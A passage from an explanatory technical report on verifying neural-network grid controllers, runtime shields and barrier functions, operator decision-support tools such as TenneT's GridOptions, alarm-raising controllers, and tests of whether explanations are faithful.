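ReLU(*z*), a common building block of neural networks, equals *z* when *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. The action is therefore positive when the voltage is low and negative when it is high. The next voltage is *x* + 0.3*a*. The property to prove is that a voltage within its limits now will also be within them at the next step.

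**Bound propagation** carries the range of possible inputs through the calculation one operation at a time:

1. Since *x* lies between 0.95 and 1.05, both 1 − *x* and *x* − 1 lie between −0.05 and 0.05.
2. Each ReLU therefore gives something between 0 and 0.05.
3. The action lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so 0.3*a* lies between −0.03 and 0.03.
4. The next voltage lies between 0.95 − 0.03 = 0.92 and 1.05 + 0.03 = 1.08.

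These bounds are correct, but they don't prove that the voltage stays within the limits, because [0.92, 1.08] is wider than the limits. The calculation comb
ined the lowest voltage with the action that lowers it most, although the controller never lowers a low voltage. The verdict at this point should therefore be "unknown" rather than "unsafe".

**Branch and bound** divides the input range and recomputes the bounds on each part. The natural split is at *x* = 1, where both ReLUs switch on or off. Below 1, the second ReLU is zero and the action lies between 0 and 0.1, so the next voltage lies between 0.95 and 1.03. Above 1, the same reasoning gives 0.97 to 1.05. Together, these bounds prove that the voltage stays within [0.95, 1.05].

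Keeping *x* as a symbol gives a tighter bound. In both halves, the next voltage is 0.6 + 0.4*x*, which lies between 0.98 and 1.02. Each step ends within the limits, so the proof applies again to the next one and the voltage never leaves its range. The controller could also tolerate an outside disturbance of up to 0.03 at every step.

Real verifiers use the same ideas with better bounds. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) describes the family of methods behind α,β-CROWN, the best-known tool. α,β-CROWN encloses the network's output between two linear functions of the input, adjusts their slopes to tighten the enclosure, and splits the problem only if the result is still inconclusive. With enough time, splitting ends in either a proof or a counterexample. But each split creates two subproblems, so a network with hundreds of ReLUs may take far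 too long to verify in practice.

**Mixed-integer encoding** turns the question into an optimisation problem. Suppose a ReLU has input *ẑ*, which lies between a negative number *L* and a positive number *U*, and output *z*. A variable *r* that can only be 0 or 1 then describes the ReLU exactly:

*z* ≥ 0,  *z* ≥ *ẑ*,  *z* ≤ *U*·*r*,  *z* ≤ *ẑ* − *L*·(1 − *r*)

If *r* is 0, the first and third conditions force *z* to 0. If *r* is 1, the second and fourth force *z* to equal *ẑ*. A solver can search for the input that produces the highest next voltage. For the invented controller, the solver would find a maximum of 1.02, which again proves that the upper limit holds. The encoding needs one variable like *r* for each ReLU, and solving time can rise steeply as the number of ReLUs grows, so small decision trees remain easier to verify.

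### From classifiers to power flow

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, applied these methods to power systems. The networks they verified were classifiers, not controllers, and labelled operating points as safe or unsafe, for instance by whether the grid met the N-1 rule. They used the mixed-integer encoding to calculate how far the inputs could move from a given point before the classification changed.

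Large networks can be hard to verify. For a 162-bus grid, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis tried to verify a network with four layers of 100 ReLUs and had no answer after 50 minutes. They then retrained it with 80% of its weights set to zero. The sparse version took about 22 seconds to verify on a laptop, and its test accuracy was slightly higher, at 99.7% compared with 99.3%. Retraining a network this way takes little effort, and a grid company could ask a supplier to try it.

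The calculation also showed that the sparse network accepted at least one unsafe operating point. Starting from zero generation, no safe point existed until at least one input had moved by 66.2% of its range, but the network first classified a point as safe at 65.2%. In a smaller test on 14 buses, changing the inputs by 0.5% was enough to turn a correct "safe" classification into an incorrect "unsafe" one.

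These proofs establish which label the network gives, not whether the label is right. On another 162-bus grid, with a harder security criterion, a network labelled 609 of 13,944 unsafe test points as safe. A proof that the label stays the same around one of those points would only guarantee that the network repeats the mistake at nearby unsafe points.

Later work moved from classifiers to networks that determine how to run the grid. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) reformulated verification problems that include the grid's equations in the form that modern verifiers accept. Giraud and colleagues then verified networks that approximate optimal power flow, the calculation that finds the cheapest generator settings within the grid's limits. Their main design takes the demand at every bus as input and predicts the voltages, which software uses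 to calculate line flows and generator outputs.

Each network has two versions. The ordinary version learned from solved examples, with penalties for violations in those examples. The other version also had a penalty on the worst violation that bound propagation could not rule out. The table shows the largest violation that could still occur for any loads between 60% and 100% of nominal. Voltages are in per unit, and a zero means the limit is proven to hold throughout this range.

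| Grid | Time limit | Voltage, ordinary training | Voltage, training with bounds | Line flow, ordinary training | Line flow, training with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 100 s | 3.44 | 0.13 | 10.96 | 0 |
| 118 buses | 100 s | 1.32 | 0.38 | 8.25 | 0.61 |
| 300 buses | 300 s | 2.73 | 0.37 | 5.28 | 0.71 |
| 793 buses | 300 s | 53.0 | 0.35 | 38.33 | 2.12 |

Giraud and colleagues write that they verified all operational constraints on these grids, meaning that they calculated a guaranteed ceiling on each kind of violation. They proved that there would be no violations only for line flows on the smallest grid. On the 793-bus grid, a ceiling of 0.35 means that a bus with an upper limit of 1.05 might reach 1.40, which no grid company would accept. Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that the figure may have to fall further before wide use. A company that asks a supplier for a "verified"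 controller should therefore also ask for the ceiling on each kind of violation.

The ceilings may also be far above anything the networks would do. In 5,000 test cases on the 793-bus grid, the largest voltage violation was 0.01 for the ordinary network and 0.05 for the network trained with bounds. The ordinary network's true worst case therefore lies between 0.01 and 53.0. Training with bounds clearly made the network easier to verify, but the tests don't show that it became safer. The network trained with bounds also matched demand at individual buses less well (84.9% on average for active power, down from 89.5%) and took 42% longer to train.

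With this design, the ceilings stayed high even when the range of loads was narrowed to a very small one, because the formulas that convert voltages into flows and generator outputs make the bounds loose. Networks that predict generator settings directly had broadly similar ceilings on generator output over the full range of loads, but narrowing the range brought nearly all their ceilings close to zero. But that design needs an iterative solver to work out the line flows, and the verifier could not analyze the solver's calculation.

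Some of the remaining violations concern generator output, and Giraud and colleagues note that software can clamp a setting to its limit. This works for the generator, but it changes the flows elsewhere, so the ceilings calculated for the lines under the original solution no longer apply.

### Searching for the worst case

Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, studied a task closer to topology control. In dry regions, companies sometimes switch off power lines to prevent wildfires. Choosing the best lines is slow, and one method takes more than 15 hours on a 118-bus grid. Chevalier and colleagues trained neural networks to choose the lines, then asked how many consumers those choices could leave without power.

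They treated this as a contest in which an attacker picks the loads and fire risks, the neural network switches lines in response, and a defender adjusts the power plants to keep as many consumers supplied as possible. The attacker could change each load by up to 25%. An optimisation program searched for the attacker's best move on grids with 14, 24 and 118 buses, testing four neural networks on each grid.

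In all 12 cases, the search found more lost load than the worst of 100 random tests. With the largest network, it found 42% more on the 118-bus grid and 2.6 times as much on the 24-bus grid. Each search took about 1 to 31 seconds, even though the largest networks had nearly 10 million parameters. A company that relied on 100 random tests would have seriously underestimated how much lost load these controllers could cause.

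However, the result is only a lower bound on the damage the network can cause, and a cleverer attack might cause more. A safety guarantee would need an upper bound, which Chevalier and colleagues plan to add. Until then, the method is better suited to rejecting a controller than to approving one.

### Limits of scale

Proving something about one output is easier than proving something about a controller that keeps acting. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes both tasks. Open-loop verification checks the network's output for a set of inputs, while closed-loop verification checks how a system behaves over some period under the network's control. In a closed loop, loose bounds can get looser with each step. If the bounds [0.92, 1.08] from the voltage example become the next input range, simple bound propagation gives [0.872, 1.128]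 one step later, although the real voltage is moving towards 1.

The closed-loop problems in the 2026 competition are still small. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark of nine control tasks in which a verifier must show that a controlled system stays safe from every state that a safety certificate accepts. The state in these tasks has between two and six dimensions, whereas Dmitruka and Freivalds' 14-substation grid has about 170 inputs and the regional grid discussed in the previous section has 1,429.

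Network size matters less than it might appear from these figures. The same competition includes an image network with 138 million parameters, but its properties concern small changes to single images. A grid controller has to work in every state the grid might plausibly reach, which is a far larger set. The N-1 rule adds further checks, because each property must also hold after the loss of any single line.

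Stability is hard to prove even without a neural network. One test of whether a grid would remain stable after a disturbance uses several solutions of the power-flow equations, including some at which the grid could never settle. *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (Ergür, Lindberg and Miller, 2026) reports that the largest realistic network for which anyone has provably found all the solutions has 20 nodes. Proving that voltages and flows stay within their limits is therefore much more achievable than proving stability.

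Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, did so once while solving 3,164 problems. A company could reduce this risk by running two unrelated tools. Ladner and colleagues eventually want verifiers to produce proofs that separate software could check. Checking proofs would suit a regulator better than trusting the supplier's choice of tool.

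### Enforcing limits during operation

Engineers can avoid much of this difficulty by checking only the action the controller is currently proposing. This check doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it remains in place when the company retrains the controller, whereas a proof about the old weights would no longer apply.

A **shield** checks each proposed action and blocks or replaces it if the action would break a limit. The simplest replacement is to do nothing. For the busbar move, the shield would calculate the flows after switching and reject the move if any line's loading exceeded 1.

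**Projection** replaces a harmful action with the closest action that respects the limits. If the controller proposes *ã* in state *s*, the software solves

minimise ‖*a* − *ã*‖² over all available actions *a*

subject to *ρ*ₗ(*s*, *a*) ≤ 1 for every line *l*, and *V*ᵐⁱⁿ ≤ *V*ᵦ(*s*, *a*) ≤ *V*ᵐᵃˣ for every bus *b*

Here *ρ*ₗ is the loading of line *l* and *V*ᵦ the voltage at bus *b* after the action. This correction suits generator settings, which can change by small amounts. A busbar move cannot be made slightly smaller, so the software has to search a list of switching actions instead. The alternating-current power flow equations also make the problem hard, and a solver may fail to find an acceptable action in time. Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Optimization Learning*, builds the correction into the learned model as a final "repair or completion" layer, so training can take account of it.

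A **control barrier function** keeps the controller from approaching a limit too quickly. Engineers choose a function *h* that is zero or positive in every safe state and negative outside, so that it measures the remaining margin. For a controller that acts in steps, the condition is

*h*(*x*ₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − *γ*)·*h*(*x*ₜ), with 0 < *γ* ≤ 1

The margin may shrink by at most the fraction *γ* at each step, so it can never fall below zero if it starts at or above zero. For a system that changes continuously, with d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*a*, the corresponding condition is

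∇*h*(*x*) · [*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*a*] ≥ −*α*(*h*(*x*))

where *α* is an increasing function with *α*(0) = 0. The guarantee requires that every safe state has at least one available action that meets the condition. Proving this is the difficult part, and the small control tasks in the 2026 competition test something similar.

**Fallback control** switches to a simpler controller that engineers trust. In Lademann and colleagues' factory, rule-based control took over when the buffer temperature left its permitted range. That is reasonable for a heating network, where briefly leaving the range does little harm. If a system must never leave its range, the switch has to happen earlier, while the trusted controller can still keep it there.

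The voltage example shows how the four methods differ. Suppose the voltage is 1.04 and a different, opaque controller proposes an action of 0.1, which would raise the voltage to 1.07. The fallback is the controller verified above, and the barrier function is *h*(*x*) = 0.05 − |*x* − 1| with *γ* = 0.5. The last column adds an unexpected rise of 0.02, which could happen if a large consumer disconnects.

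| Method | Action | Next voltage | With an unexpected rise of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 0.100 | 1.070 | 1.090 |
| Shield that blocks the action and does nothing | 0 | 1.040 | 1.060 |
| Projection | 0.033 | 1.050 | 1.070 |
| Barrier condition | 0.017 | 1.045 | 1.065 |
| Fallback to the verified controller | −0.080 | 1.016 | 1.036 |

All four methods keep the voltage within 1.05 without the disturbance, but only the fallback does so with it. The shield fails even though it blocks the harmful action, because doing nothing is also unsafe. To get a guarantee, engineers have to specify the largest disturbance they want the system to withstand and include it in the check. If the disturbance could raise the voltage by up to 0.02, projection would give an action of about −0.033 and the voltage would reach at most 1.05.

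Including the disturbance makes the controller more cautious. If engineers assume very large disturbances, the check may reject every action, and the company would need a rule for that case too.

### A shield on a simulated grid

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a shield in Grid2Op. A learned policy proposes an action, and the shield simulates the grid one step ahead and vetoes the action if any line's loading would exceed a threshold. The main text describes a search for the closest safe alternative, but according to the appendix, the software replaced a vetoed action with no action. The appendix also gives the threshold as 0.98 and the possible actions as doing nothing or disconnecting a single line, so the busbar move would not be available.

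Malik compared a plain policy with a hierarchical one, in which an upper layer chooses a general action and a lower layer checks and carries it out. On the 14-bus grid, each test began with the forced loss of a line and lasted at most 200 steps. These are averages over 20 tests:

| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Vetoes per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
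| Plain policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical policy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield more than tripled the plain policy's survival time, but the average peak loading was still 1.14, well above the limit that the shield was supposed to enforce. The limits were therefore not the "hard invariants" that Malik calls them. The likely reason is the same as in the voltage example. After one line is lost, another may already be overloaded, and replacing the policy's action with no action doesn't relieve it.

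Malik's shield therefore checks actions by simulation and does not prove that they are safe. It predicts one future state from one set of assumptions, and it does not guarantee that its replacement action is safe. Malik acknowledges that an overload may develop more than one step ahead, and suggests that future work extend the prediction further.

The hierarchical controller's much better result probably owes little to the shield, which intervened only once in every four tests. The study doesn't report how the hierarchical policy did without the shield in these tests. It does report this for a larger grid, on which none of the controllers had trained:

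| Controller | Peak line loading | Vetoes per test |
|---|---|---|
| Plain policy | 0.88 | 0 |
| Shield without hierarchy | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Hierarchical policy without shield | 0.98 | 0 |
| Hierarchical policy with shield | 0.87 | 12.4 |

All four completed the 200 steps. The shield helped the hierarchical policy, but the plain policy did almost as well without protection. The comparison for the shield alone is hard to interpret, because Malik describes the policy used with it as learned in one place and random in another. The tests were also short compared with the 8,064-step periods that Zetto and colleagues used. With such short tests and no forced outages, the larger grid may have been too easy to show how much a shield helps.

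The study's tables label some versions "CBF", for control barrier function. But Malik never defines a barrier function *h* or shows that the barrier condition holds, so the label isn't evidence of a guarantee. A buyer who sees the term in a supplier's documents should ask for the function and a proof that it meets the condition.

To come closer to a guarantee, a shield like Malik's would have to check each action against a range of possible loads and wind output, and repeat the check for the loss of each line (the N-1 check). It would also need a fallback that engineers have verified from every state in which the shield might use it. On a grid with 200 lines, the N-1 check alone takes 200 extra power-flow calculations for each proposed action. That may be practical for congestion management but much less so for emergency control.

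Even an imperfect shield provides a useful measurement, which is how often it vetoes the policy's proposals. In the outage tests, the shield vetoed the plain policy's proposals in about one step out of seven. Malik treats frequent vetoes as a sign that a policy fits the limits poorly. A company could set a veto rate at which the fallback takes over until engineers have investigated, and it could apply that rule without understanding the policy.

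## The case for showing operators options and their consequences

A shield can keep an opaque controller within its limits, but several actions usually respect those limits, and in congestion management a person often has to choose between them. To choose, the operator needs to know what each action would do to the grid, but may not need to know the controller's reasons. The power-flow software that control rooms already trust can calculate these effects, and the calculation is the same whether a neural network, a search program or a colleague suggested the action.

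For the overloaded line, a display of options might look like this (the numbers are again invented):

| Option | Highest loading now | Highest loading after the loss of any one element | Switching actions | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.10 | 1.32 | 0 | none |
| Move the second line | 0.93 | 1.08 | 1 | none |
| Move it and rearrange a neighbouring substation | 0.90 | 0.97 | 3 | none |
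| Pay power plants to change their output | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0 | €18,000 |

Suppose the controller recommends moving the second line. Shapley values might show the operator that the loading of 1.10 contributed most to the recommendation. The table shows that the move clears the present overload but breaks the N-1 rule, and that two more switching actions would fix the violation. The operator can reject the recommendation without knowing whether it came from a quirk of the simulator, a gap in the training data or a badly chosen reward.

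### Evaluative AI

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, makes the general argument by comparing two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what the right decision is, even when unsure, and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you propose to do, gives you the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you mention. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, only three chose Bluster.

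Miller calls software that works like Prudence "evaluative AI". It may narrow down the options, but the person decides which ones to examine, and the software supplies evidence for and against each. In Miller's example, a skin lesion has seven possible diagnoses. The software narrows them to three, and the doctor asks about one, basal cell carcinoma. The lesion's location, colour and scarring support that diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape and itchiness count against it. The doctor then makes the diagnosis.

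Ordinary explanations give reasons for the recommended option and against the alternatives, so an operator who disagrees gets little help in testing another idea. Miller makes a similar complaint about readable models. A short decision tree shows the steps that led to the busbar move, but the operator still has to work out what paying the power plants would have achieved.

A long list of options isn't enough either. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who kept an open mind about every diagnosis did not do much better than those who fixated on one. The best trainees settled on a diagnosis quickly and then looked for evidence against it. On that reasoning, the most useful number in the table above is the 1.08 beside the recommended move, because it is evidence against that move.

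Miller recommends the approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, when there is time to explore the options. He concedes that it is unlikely to reduce mental effort, and that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too. In experiments with lay people, *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) found that the approach improved decisions, but *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no improvement.

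### How GridOptions finds its options

TenneT's GridOptions tool applies a version of this idea in a working control room. In the evening, operators check whether the grid is forecast to exceed its limits the next day. The tool suggests ways to relieve overloads in part of the 110-kilovolt grid, where demand to connect solar parks is high and transport capacity is short. Each option is a full-day plan that specifies how the substations are arranged in every hour.

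Operators have too many possible substation arrangements to check by hand. *Potential and challenges of AI-powered decision support for short-term system operations* (Viebahn, Naglic and colleagues, 2022), an earlier TenneT study of seven substations, found about 600,000 ways to rearrange three of them. Checking them all at one second per power-flow calculation would take about a week. In the study, a reinforcement-learning controller could clear all the overloads, which a greedy controller could not do.

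GridOptions itself does not use a learned policy, at least in the first version that Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe. It searches for plans in five steps:

1. **Calculate loadings.** A fast approximation, called DC power flow, gives the loadings for every permitted arrangement of nine substations in every hour, with and without the loss of an element.
2. **Discard most arrangements.** The software favours those that stay within the limits for many consecutive hours, and makes sure that each hour keeps some candidates.
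3. **Build plans for the day.** It gives each step from one hour's arrangement to the next a cost, and a shortest-path algorithm finds the cheapest sequence.
4. **Pick a varied selection.** It groups the plans by the substations they use and takes the best few from each group, which leaves 20 to 30 plans.
5. **Check the selection.** The simulator that TenneT already uses in operation recalculates these plans with the full alternating-current equations.

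In step 3, the cost of a plan is

Σₜ Σₖ *wₖ* · *cₖ*(*gₜ*₋₁, *gₜ*)

Here *gₜ* is the arrangement in hour *t*, and each *cₖ* measures something operators want to keep low, such as line loading or the number of switching actions. The weights *wₖ* set how much each measure counts. The software draws many random sets of weights, so one plan may accept higher loading to avoid switching, while another switches more to reduce loading. Step 4 limits near-copies in the list. If a crew is working at one substation, the operator can look for a plan that makes no changes there.

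According to Viebahn and colleagues, fairly simple plans often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%. When TenneT put the tool into use, it gave operators a fixed shortlist of plans, which the software checks against each new forecast. Calculating a new list every evening took too long, and it could overload operators, who have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they apply it. Developers revise the shortlist less often, for example once a month, after going through new plans with the operators.

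The fixed shortlist weakens the claim that consequences are all an operator needs. TenneT's operators see the consequences in the evening, but they already know the plans, partly from talking to the people who built the tool.

### The 2025 evaluation

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) records how operators use GridOptions and divides the process into 20 steps. The operator picks the day and the data, then looks at an overview table for the default plan, in which every busbar coupler (a switch that joins two busbars in a substation) stays closed. Colours mark the hours when loadings pass a warning threshold. A more detailed load-flow table shows which lines are overloaded and by how much.

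The operator then adds alternative plans to the overview, picks the most promising one and checks its load flows in the same way. Finally, a drawing of the substation shows which switches to operate, though operators sometimes skipped it because they already knew the switching actions. They never look into how the software arrived at a plan.

All eight senior operators who use the tool took part, though not in every test:

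| Measure | Score out of 100 | Number of operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0.0 | 3 |

Each operator worked through 11 sub-tasks in the control room, and nobody failed any of them. Four operators needed no help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. The task-success score therefore shows that operators could navigate the tool, but not that they chose good plans.

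The usability score is weaker evidence, because two of the three operators had been selected for doing especially well on the sub-tasks. A workload of exactly zero suggests the tests were undemanding. The trust questionnaire showed that the operators had little experience with AI tools and differed on how much transparency they needed, so some may want reasons as well as consequences.

The study's main gap is that no operator faced a case in which the tool offered poor options. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge this. They add that high workload or stress might change the results, and that the operators made too few mistakes to show how well they recover from them. TenneT could test how operators respond to poor options by giving them a list without an acceptable plan in a training simulator and counting how many decide to pay power plants instead.

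### Options that never reach the screen

A list can also be poor because it omits the best plan, which is harder for an operator to notice. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, studied one heavily congested day on part of TenneT's grid. With the default arrangement, the worst N-1 loading was above 100% in almost every hour and peaked at 144%. They compared an exact method with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly combines and alters promising plans.

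The exact method uses the fact that a sensible plan changes the arrangement only a few times a day. With five changes, there are 33,649 ways to choose the hours at which they happen. Each choice divides the day into blocks with a constant arrangement, and the best loading for a block *B* is

*L*(*B*) = min*_g* max*_t*∈*_B* *ℓ*(*g*, *t*)

where *ℓ*(*g*, *t*) is the worst N-1 loading with arrangement *g* in hour *t*. A plan's loading is the highest value among its blocks, so the software can optimise each block separately and doesn't have to try every combination. Once it had the loadings for all arrangements, it needed less than three minutes.

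It found plans that kept the loading below 100% all day, including some with a single change of arrangement. The evolutionary search found none in 30 minutes. An operator who saw only its results would reasonably have concluded that switching could not clear the overloads, even if every loading on the screen had been calculated correctly, and might have paid power plants unnecessarily. GridOptions uses a different search, which Groeneveld and colleagues did not test, and their results cover only one day.

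Operators can't be shown every plan either. The exact method found 163.8 million plans that no other plan beat, where beating a plan means scoring at least as well on all four measures and better on at least one. The measures were the worst loading, the number of couplers open at once, the number of changes, and the hours spent away from the default arrangement. Many of the plans scored identically, but that still left 83 different trade-offs, and somebody has to decide which ones operators see.

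So the question "why this action?" partly becomes "why these options?". With the exact method, an engineer can answer by pointing to the measures and the selection rules. If a learned policy proposes the options, their selection becomes opaque again. This could happen, because Groeneveld and colleagues suggest training a fast controller to imitate their exact method. The opacity would do less damage than in a controller that acts alone, because the simulator would still expose many bad options, but it would not reveal a good option that the policy had left out.

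### Controllers that warn before they fail

Operators can compare options only if they know that a decision needs their attention, so a controller that handles routine congestion by itself has to call them in time. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2022) describes how the 2021 contest in the Learning to Run a Power Network series tested this. Besides running a simulated grid, each controller had to raise an alarm when it had low confidence in its own actions and identify which of three regions the trouble would come from.

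A controller that raised alarms constantly would be useless, even though it would catch every failure. The organisers therefore gave each controller an "attention budget" of at most three points. Each alarm used one point, and the budget recovered by 1.5 points a day, which allows about one alarm every 16 hours in the long run.

Scoring depended on what happened next:

- If the grid survived the whole week, the controller got 100 points.
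- If the grid failed without a valid alarm, it lost 200 points.
- If the grid failed after a valid alarm, the score depended on the timing and the region.

An alarm was valid between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure. Any later, an operator would not have time to study the problem, and any earlier, the alarm would be too vague. For an alarm *m* minutes ahead, the reported scores fit

100 × [1 − ((35 − *m*) / 25)²] × *F*

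where *F* is 1 for the right region and about 0.67 for a wrong one. (The formula printed in the paper lacks the square.) An alarm 35 minutes ahead in the right region therefore earned the full 100 points, and one 45 minutes ahead in a wrong region earned 56. These scores made up 30% of the final result, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

The two best controllers each kept the grid running in 16 of 24 test weeks. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its eight failures and the runner-up before four. Judging by the scores, only one of those nine alarms named the right region. The winner raised about 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 during the test, so most of its alarms did not come shortly before a failure. Some may have been about real problems that the controller then solved itself, but an operator would still have had to look into them.

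The contest's winner used a neural network to predict the effects of up to four actions in a row, simulated the best sequences, and raised an alarm only if none of them relieved the overload. An operator could inspect the same simulations. But this method can't give much notice of a sudden event, and several failures without a valid alarm came soon after the contest's software disconnected an important line.

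Better controllers may also be harder to predict. Marot and colleagues tried a simple rule that raised an alarm when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. The rule gave successful alarms in 14 of 24 scenarios for a controller that never acted, but in only 10 for one that searched for good actions. Adding simulations of further line losses raised these numbers to 21 and 13. The passive controller fails in obvious ways, while the active one solves the easy problems and fails on the difficult ones.

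No operators took part in the contest, and the attention budget only roughly models a person's attention. The contest tested whether controllers can predict their own failures. A controller would need this ability before people could reasonably trust it, but the contest did not measure trust.

### The AI4REALNET framework

Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, place displays of options within a wider scheme for power grids, railways and air traffic. The framework comes from AI4REALNET, the European project behind the AINETUS assistant, and distinguishes three ways to divide the work:

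- **AI-assisted full human control:** the software gathers information and may offer options, and the person decides and acts.
- **Joint decision-making:** both can decide and act, so each has to know what the other is doing. The software can also learn from the person's choices, and the person from the software's.
- **Full AI-based control:** the software carries out well-defined tasks by itself, and the person decides which tasks to give it. If something fails, people must be able to take back detailed control.

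Leyli-abadi and colleagues put GridOptions in the first group. They argue that TenneT should consider closer collaboration only after the tool has proved reliable, robust and explainable, but they set no thresholds for these. In their case study, they compare the tool's functions with the framework but do not test whether the framework leads to better decisions.

Unlike the approach Miller proposes, GridOptions doesn't yet let operators enter their own plan and see it beside the software's suggestions. Responding to a person's own plan is what distinguishes Miller's Prudence from Bluster. Leyli-abadi and colleagues recommend adding this feature, alerting operators when the tool suggests an action they haven't seen before, and showing how uncertain its results are.

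### Time, simulation and judgement

Comparing options takes time. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) found that people solving word puzzles took 48.5 seconds per decision when they explored evidence without a recommendation, and 28.9 seconds when they got only a recommendation. The extra 20 seconds would hardly matter to someone planning the next day, but might matter to an operator who has ten minutes to deal with a line at 1.10 and three other alarms to answer. Emergency control would still need automatic shields.

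The approach also depends on the simulator. A loading below 100% in Groeneveld and colleagues' calculations does not mean that voltages are acceptable or that the grid would stay stable after a fault. GridOptions reduces the problem by repeating the power-flow calculation with the full equations, but it still relies on forecasts, and its developers say that day-ahead data usually contain errors. If the wind picks up more than expected, a plan that showed a loading of 0.97 might produce 1.03. Showing a range for each loading, instead of a single figure, would warn the operator of this.

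Some consequences may be missing from the display. The German research project *InnOpTEM* developed four ways to optimise switching and concluded that operators would still have to check the results extensively before using them. These checks cover faults on busbars, short-circuit currents, and power that shifts into lower-voltage grids.

Operators therefore have to recognise a bad option even when its numbers look good. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed operators proposed arrangements, asked whether they would implement them and, if not, why, and turned the answers into constraints for the software. This should improve the lists that operators see. But these operators had learned to judge switching plans by making their own. If a company's new operators only ever choose from a list, it may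 eventually have nobody who can explain why a proposed arrangement is bad.

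## Do explanations describe what the controller computes?

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the controller computes. It differs from plausibility, which is how much sense the explanation makes to someone who knows the field. High loading is a sensible reason for a busbar move, so an engineer will probably accept that explanation even if the policy was responding to the hour of the day.

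Energy studies sometimes check only whether an explanation is plausible. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) applies SHAP to a neural network that detects electrical faults from three currents and three voltages. The average SHAP shares of the six inputs range from 0.07 to 0.13, and the study concludes that the network learned physically meaningful relations. But an engineer would expect all six inputs to matter in a fault, so almost any ranking would have seemed plausible.

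### How to test faithfulness

The usual test of an explanation in reinforcement learning, according to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is to remove the inputs it marks as critical and measure how far the controller's performance falls. Removing inputs marked unimportant should change little. If hiding three top-ranked measurements cuts survival on a simulated grid from 92% to 40%, and hiding three low-ranked ones leaves it at 90%, the ranking has some support. However, the policy may have failed only because it was never trained on states with those measurements missing. The test can also miss an important input, because without it the policy might choose a different switching action that works equally well.

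Researchers can also test an explanation method on a model whose rule they already know, which is easy with readable controllers. For example, a company could run SHAP on a distilled decision tree and check whether SHAP assigns the largest shares to measurements the tree used to reach its decision. A method that fails on a small tree is unlikely to do better on a neural network, but one that passes may still fail on the network.

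Another test is to replace the model's weights with random numbers. This destroys what the network learned, so the explanation should change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested methods that highlight the pixels behind an image classification. They randomised the classifiers' weights one layer at a time, from the output backwards. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could memorise but not use to classify new images.

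Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the output back through the network, failed. Its pictures stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomised, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines without using the network. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several rounds of randomisation, but the signs of the shares stopped correlating with the originals almost immediately.

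Later work narrowed these findings. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results depend on the task, and that guided backpropagation passes the checks when each image contains several objects and only one determines the label. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), a version of SHAP did respond to random weights, and the outcome depended on how the researchers randomised them. The original warning against judging explanations by eye still applies to an engineer who sees line loading at the top of a list and accepts the explanation without testing it.

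KernelSHAP and LIME can easily pass the weight test because they query the model, and different outputs normally lead to different explanations. Their main weakness is that these queries use artificial states.

### Why grid data are difficult: three buses

Suppose three identical lines connect three buses in a triangle. Power plants feed in *P*₁ at bus 1 and *P*₂ at bus 2, and consumers at bus 3 use all of it. The route to bus 3 through the other plant's bus is twice as long as the direct line, so it carries half as much. In the DC approximation, the flow from bus 1 to bus 3 is therefore

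*F*₁₃ = ⅔*P*₁ + ⅓*P*₂

The first two columns below show states that can occur. The third shows a state that KernelSHAP might build when it treats only *F*₁₃ as known and fills in everything else from the reference state. All values are in megawatts.

| Measurement | Reference | Present | Artificial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant at bus 1 | 300 | 600 | 300 |
| Plant at bus 2 | 300 | 450 | 300 |
| Flow from bus 1 to bus 2 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
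| Flow from bus 1 to bus 3 | 300 | 550 | 550 |
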